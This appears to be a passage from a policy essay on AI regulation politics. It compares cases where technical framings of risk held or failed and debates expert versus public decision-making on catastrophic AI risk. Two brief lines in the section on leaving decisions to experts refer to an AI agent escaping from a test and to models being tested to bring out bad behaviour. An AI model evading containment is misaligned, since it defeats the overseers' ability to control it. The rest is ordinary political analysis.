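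A bill's sponsors can also look for a policy field where it will meet less opposition, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". They surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Sponsors kept support from both parties by placing AI in fields where the parties weren't already fighting, and by relying on speakers both sides trusted, such as academics. Child safety has often been such a field. New York's legislature passed a bill on children's chatbots unanimously in 2026, according to *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, by the campaign group Tech Oversight. But Colorado's chatbot bill met far more opposition, so the choice of field helps but doesn't guarantee agreement.

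### The cases side by side

The table below compares the causes across American cases. "Partly" means a cause was weak, late or present in only some of the disputes. Groups count as facing costs if they expected to pay for the harm or the remedy.

| Case | Known victims | Focusing event | Experts openly split | Organised groups facing costs | Forum outside expert bodies | Existing party conflict | Business sought quiet | Technical framing |
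|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bias | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Failed |
| Chatbot injuries | Yes | Partly | Little | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Failed |
| Catastrophic AI risk before mid-2026 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly held |
| Catastrophic AI risk since mid-2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Failed |
| Recombinant DNA, Asilomar 1975 | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Held |
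| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge 1976 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| Nuclear power, 1971–78 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Failed |
| Nuclear power after Three Mile Island | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Failed |

A technical framing can fail without known victims, as it did in Cambridge, in the nuclear disputes before 1979 and over catastrophic AI risk in 2026. It can also fail without a focusing event, since Cambridge and the early nuclear disputes had no major accident. It can even fail without party conflict, which was missing from Cambridge and from most of the fight over chatbots, though party conflict may still be what turns attention into polarisation.

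A technical framing can hold without business efforts to keep the issue quiet, and it can fail despite them. At Asilomar, scientists kept control of the issue with hardly any industry involvement, while the nuclear industry lost control of its issue despite having many advantages.

The role of expert disagreement is harder to judge. It isn't enough by itself to make a technical framing fail, since experts disagreed about catastrophic AI risk before mid-2026 and the framing held. Whether it is necessary depends on how one reads the chatbot cases. The main participants in those cases were parents, lawyers and politicians, but specialists do disagree about how far a chatbot can cause a suicide. If that counts as an open split among experts, every failure involved one.

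That leaves two factors that were both present, at least partly, whenever the framing failed: organised groups with something to lose and a forum outside the expert bodies. The comparison can't separate their effects, because groups look for a forum and are also drawn to any that already exists. It's also unclear whether the forum is a cause, since an issue that has reached a council or a ballot has already partly left the experts' control. Asilomar and Cambridge are the most helpful pair because the science barely changed in the 16 months between them, but the decision moved to people who could stop a laboratory and didn't have to be biologists.

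The events of 2026 are the hardest to interpret because a break-in, a researcher's resignation, a costly proposal and a president's attack all came within about two months. Nobody can tell from this case alone which of them was essential. Seven causes that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and the table's eight rows cover at most eight of them. All eight rows are also well-known disputes. Many technical questions never caused a public argument, and including more of them might show that groups and forums are often present even when no argument follows.

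Victims may matter mainly because they can take an issue to court. A private person usually needs an injury to sue in an American court, so Megan Garcia could sue over her son's death, but someone who only fears extinction probably could not. No injury is needed to bring an issue before a city council or legislature, or to put it on a ballot. This would explain why bias and chatbot injuries went to court early, while catastrophic risk had to wait until politicians were willing to take it up.

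## Whether the public or experts should decide on catastrophic risk

By the autumn of 2026 politicians had taken up catastrophic AI risk, but people who want to reduce that risk disagree about whether political attention helps. Some would leave most decisions to specialists, while others want voters and legislatures to debate and settle them. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts, such as whether experts act faster and whether party conflict stops laws from passing.

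### The case for leaving it to experts

The details of AI rules are hard to get right. California's SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, but Hindustan Times reports that it didn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, because the models were in an "evaluation phase" meant to bring out bad behaviour. Someone who knew how companies test models might have spotted the gap. But expert advice doesn't guarantee that gaps will be caught, since Gavin Newsom had consulted a group of academics before he signed the law.

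Experts also admit that they can't measure the risk well. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists from government, business, universities and campaign groups how far they agreed with 98 statements. Most thought that reliable methods for estimating AI risks are lacking. An expert's rough estimate may still be much better than a legislator's, but it deserves less deference than people give to an engineer's calculations for a bridge.

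Speed is another argument for experts, since models improve within months and a legislature can take years to pass a law. But experts are not always faster. The EU's standards committee fell behind schedule, while the Cambridge city council called for a halt to risky DNA research about a month after the plan reached it. Experts are probably faster at working out why an AI agent escaped from a test than at writing rules.

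Some people also worry about party conflict over AI safety, usually with climate change in mind. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* warns that if one party came to oppose safety measures completely, there would be little long-term hope of averting the dangers.

### What happened to climate policy

In 1990 more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats thought the American government spent too little on the environment. Over the next two decades Republican support for more spending fell steeply, while Democratic support hardly changed. Presidents later joined or left the Paris climate agreement according to their party.

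Jeffrey Heninger studied this change for the research group AI Impacts and thinks it was avoidable. According to his summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. This gave fossil fuel companies an opening. The resulting partisanship made environmentalism less effective without making it more popular. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* adds that the division is much weaker in other countries, so environmental issues don't automatically become partisan.

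*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* accepts that the parties moved apart but finds little evidence that environmentalists' choices caused it. The reviewer suggests that conflict became inevitable in the 1990s, when politicians proposed policies that would seriously reduce fossil fuel profits. On this view, a more careful movement could have stayed on good terms with both parties only by asking for little. The reviewer adds that without Al Gore, the parties might have agreed to do nothing serious, which would not have been much of an achievement.

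The reviewer's theory that costly proposals cause political conflict has so far fit AI quite well. The fight over SB 1047 began when the bill threatened to cost developers money, and Donald Trump attacked the "AI Hoax" just after Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. If the theory is right, keeping quiet only delays the conflict.

Congress wasn't deadlocked on AI by the end of 2026 either. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, because the issue is less partisan in Congress than Trump's position suggests. He thinks some measures might get 70 votes or more, and that nobody in Congress is happy that China may be able to steal American companies' models. The main obstacle is the president's veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override. But the parties took years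 to move apart on the environment, so a few months of cooperation on AI is weak evidence that the cooperation will last.

### The case for open contest

Even a perfect estimate of a risk doesn't determine whether people should accept it. Suppose experts agree that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster but would also speed up cancer research (the figure is invented). A cancer patient and a healthy person could both understand the estimate and still disagree about releasing the model. The experts' training gives them no special authority to settle that disagreement.

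The strongest argument for letting experts decide is that democracies routinely let specialists make decisions that involve values. Central bankers weigh inflation against jobs, and medicines regulators weigh side effects against cures. But legislatures set the goals of those bodies and can change them. For catastrophic AI risk, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice largely let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

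Industry influence is a further reason to distrust technical bodies, and experts themselves worry about it. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), Schuett's respondents gave an average of 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds. That was the second-highest score of all 98. They gave the lowest score, −1.43, to letting AI companies set thresholds alone, but they also rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). Their answers depended partly on where they worked:

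| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds should pick out models that need more scrutiny | −0.17 | +0.79 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | +0.52 |
| Companies should tell an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold | +0.50 | +1.33 |

These gaps can arise without anyone being dishonest, since people in companies may know about practical problems that others overlook. But whoever selects the members of an expert panel can partly determine its conclusions.

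Industry influences open politics too. According to Hindustan Times, the safety laws in California and New York would have had higher penalties and exposed companies to more liability if groups such as Leading the Future hadn't opposed them. But voters could find out who had opposed those laws, whereas campaigners couldn't find out who the experts on the EU's AI standards worked for.

The public may want to leave some decisions to experts who don't depend on AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails.

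Supporters of open contest also argue that rules without public backing are easy to reverse. Revoking Joe Biden's executive order on AI did Trump little political harm. Yet public backing alone doesn't seem to be enough to protect rules. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of six countries in which citizens did not favour the deregulation their governments were pursuing. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but Congress had still passed no law to slow it down. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't change votes, and few voters ranked AI among their top issues. So supporters of open contest need voters to care about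 AI as well as agree with them.

A Washington Post editorial quoted in The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* proposed relying on the courts instead. If companies face ruinous damages for reckless behaviour, nobody has to decide in advance how much risk is tolerable. Ezra Klein of the New York Times objected that punishing those responsible won't help once AI runs amok. Liability also deters a company much less when the possible damage far exceeds everything it owns, because the company would lose the same amount in bankruptcy whether it killed thousands of people or millions.

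### Whether to seek public attention

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wants stronger rules on advanced AI but doubts that public attention will produce good ones. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* (April 2026) that once an aspect of AI becomes prominent, policy on it depends more on the economy and the public mood than on the merits. Politicians attach AI to the causes they already have, as Bernie Sanders did when he made a pause part of his long fight against big corporations. Leicht accepts that public anger is effective at blocking policies. It helped defeat the proposed bans on state AI laws because people who agreed on little else could all oppose them, though they then disagreed about what to do instead.

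One of his examples is a bill that Sanders introduced in the spring of 2026 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing member of the House. It would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and stop it raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticises the bill for never defining "safe" or "effective".

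Events the following autumn only partly supported Leicht's view. Once the risk of extinction was in the news, some members of Congress proposed fairly precise bipartisan measures, such as placing government auditors inside AI companies. But voters' clearest decisions were against data centres, and blocking a data centre in one county may only move it to another.

Leicht wants to keep advanced-AI safety out of campaigns for as long as possible while legislators work out a compromise. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes GAAIA, a federal bill of the kind he supports, which would block state laws on AI model development for three years. He thinks it would start to build the federal machinery that regulation needs. Critics feared that it might override some child-safety laws without adequately replacing them, while some senior Republicans thought it overrode too few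 state laws. The attempt at technocratic compromise therefore met the same dispute over state laws as the public campaigns had.

He is uneasy about the democratic objection to his plan. He answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution first, and voters can then judge them on the result. That is a reasonable account of representative government, but he also wants the rival AI campaign groups to coordinate their spending so that politicians don't raise the subject. Donors would then help decide what voters hear about. And if the quiet approach fails badly enough, there may be no later election in which voters can judge the result.

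Much of the dispute over tactics depends on how much a modest law would achieve. Suppose quiet talks have a 50% chance of producing a modest law, and a loud campaign has a 20% chance of producing a strong one (these numbers are invented too). If the modest law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the strong one by 5, the campaign would cut the risk by 1 point on average and the talks by 0.5. If the modest law would cut the risk by 3 points instead, the talks would be the better choice, with an average cut of 1.5 points. Leicht concedes that people who think disaster is very likely will take any progress they can get, however unreliable.

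Transformer is nearly as worried about populism as Leicht, but thinks it may be the only way for catastrophic risk to get political attention, since strict technocratic rules looked even less likely. It calls catastrophic risk a "very junior partner" in the movement against AI, because environmental groups and unions have more members and bigger lobbies. When Ocasio-Cortez presented the data-centre bill, she used the word "existential" for deepfakes and electricity costs, much as Kamala Harris had used it in 2023. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First says that people who worry about everyday harms may also believe in "Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films. This is plausible, but a coalition can agree about the dangers and still drop one of them when it negotiates a bill.

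In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, garrison (2026) argued that campaigners worry too much about partisan allies. In garrison's view, when a politician adopts a truly popular issue, the politician looks better and the issue looks no worse. Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which police use to track cars, many right-wingers said they disliked him but agreed.

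These examples show that partisan pressure can work on an issue where most people already agree, but not that the agreement survives it. Environmental spending was popular in both parties in 1990, but Republicans later turned against it. The post has a better point about Trump. Most federal laws will need his signature until 2029, and he is unlikely to accept something he thinks will hurt the stock market unless voters make refusing worse for him.

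*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset. It advises campaigners to fight for AI rules, keep their other opinions to themselves and find champions in both parties. One reader replied that the left already wants to restrain AI and is the natural ally. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, drew a different lesson from the climate campaign. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that campaigners shouldn't trust industry or let it set the narrative.

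The AI Now Institute also wants a public fight, but about who holds power rather than about extinction. In a 2025 report it argued that "technically framed bias" and existential risk are often remote from people's material lives, and that campaigners should concentrate on data centres, wages and prices. It cites local activists in the Netherlands and Chile who got data-centre construction paused. The success of such campaigns in the midterms suggests that the institute is right about what mobilises people. Its view of existential risk as remote has held up less well, since extinction dominated American politics for part of September 2026. Weakening AI companies would not necessarily make them safer, since a company short of money may cut its spending on safety.

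Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society doubts that campaigners should accept "safety" as the goal. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that when Harry Truman's officials promised black Americans safety from "lawless violence", they made lawful violence by the state look legitimate. In her account, reformers therefore ended up improving police procedure while the prisons grew. Chen fears that AI policy will likewise produce audits and reporting rules, and leave nobody able to challenge mass data collection or the weakening of workers.

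The analogy explains how a safety programme could displace larger demands, but one case from another field can't show that this usually happens. Critics would also have to show that those demands had a real chance of success without the safety programme. Sanders, at least, has asked in a single bill for both a pause on safety grounds and a redistribution of AI's profits.

### Dividing the work

Several proposals leave value judgements to the public and measurements to experts. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* discusses stating the tolerable risk directly instead of setting a limit on capabilities. For example, a rule could limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A parliament could set the limit and the amount of damage, and specialists could estimate whether a model exceeds the limit.

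The Netherlands already does something similar for floods. Its flood standards, in law since 2017, aim to keep the yearly chance of dying in a flood to no more than 1 in 100,000 for everyone living behind a dike. Engineers work out how strong each stretch of dike must be. They have long records of storms and water levels, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that when experts discussed such thresholds around the 2025 AI summit in Paris, some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

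The division is less clear than it looks because experts disagree. Suppose a parliament tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and three teams put a model's risk at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50. The parliament would allow the model if it used the middle estimate but forbid it if it used the average, about 7 in 1,000. Choosing between them means deciding how cautious to be, so the parliament would have to make that choice too.

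A citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen largely by lot who hear evidence and make recommendations, could help with decisions about catastrophic risk. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* would have assemblies set out how much risk society should bear, fix the limits of emergency powers in advance, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It would leave specialists to diagnose technical incidents, because assemblies work slowly and some of the information could be dangerous to share.

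The French climate convention, a citizens' assembly of 150 members, turned a target for cutting emissions into concrete policies. The members worked well together, but Emmanuel Macron, who had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", rejected or weakened many of them. The members gave his government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken account of their work. Ireland's assembly on abortion had far more effect. It recommended liberalising the law in 2017, and two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in a referendum the next year. However, the Irish question was simpler, and voters had argued about it for decades.

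Organisers have begun to hold public deliberations on AI. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI discrimination law. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares their views with those of control groups, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from wider changes in opinion. The following month, 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Universities ran both events, so no legislature had to act on the results, and Colorado replaced its law seven months later. The American discussion was also about software that makes decisions about individuals, which is much easier to picture than loss of control.

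Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a worldwide deliberation, using their own models to combine the answers. It admits that the result would have limited legitimacy. The companies would also choose the questions, and they would have an interest in not asking whether to build the next model at all.

The 1976 review board in Cambridge is a more encouraging precedent for catastrophic risk. Its members were mostly laypeople, but an elected council was waiting for their answer and had called for a halt to the riskiest work until it came. To copy this for AI, a government would have to delay a model's release while ordinary people heard the evidence, and the developer would lose money each week.
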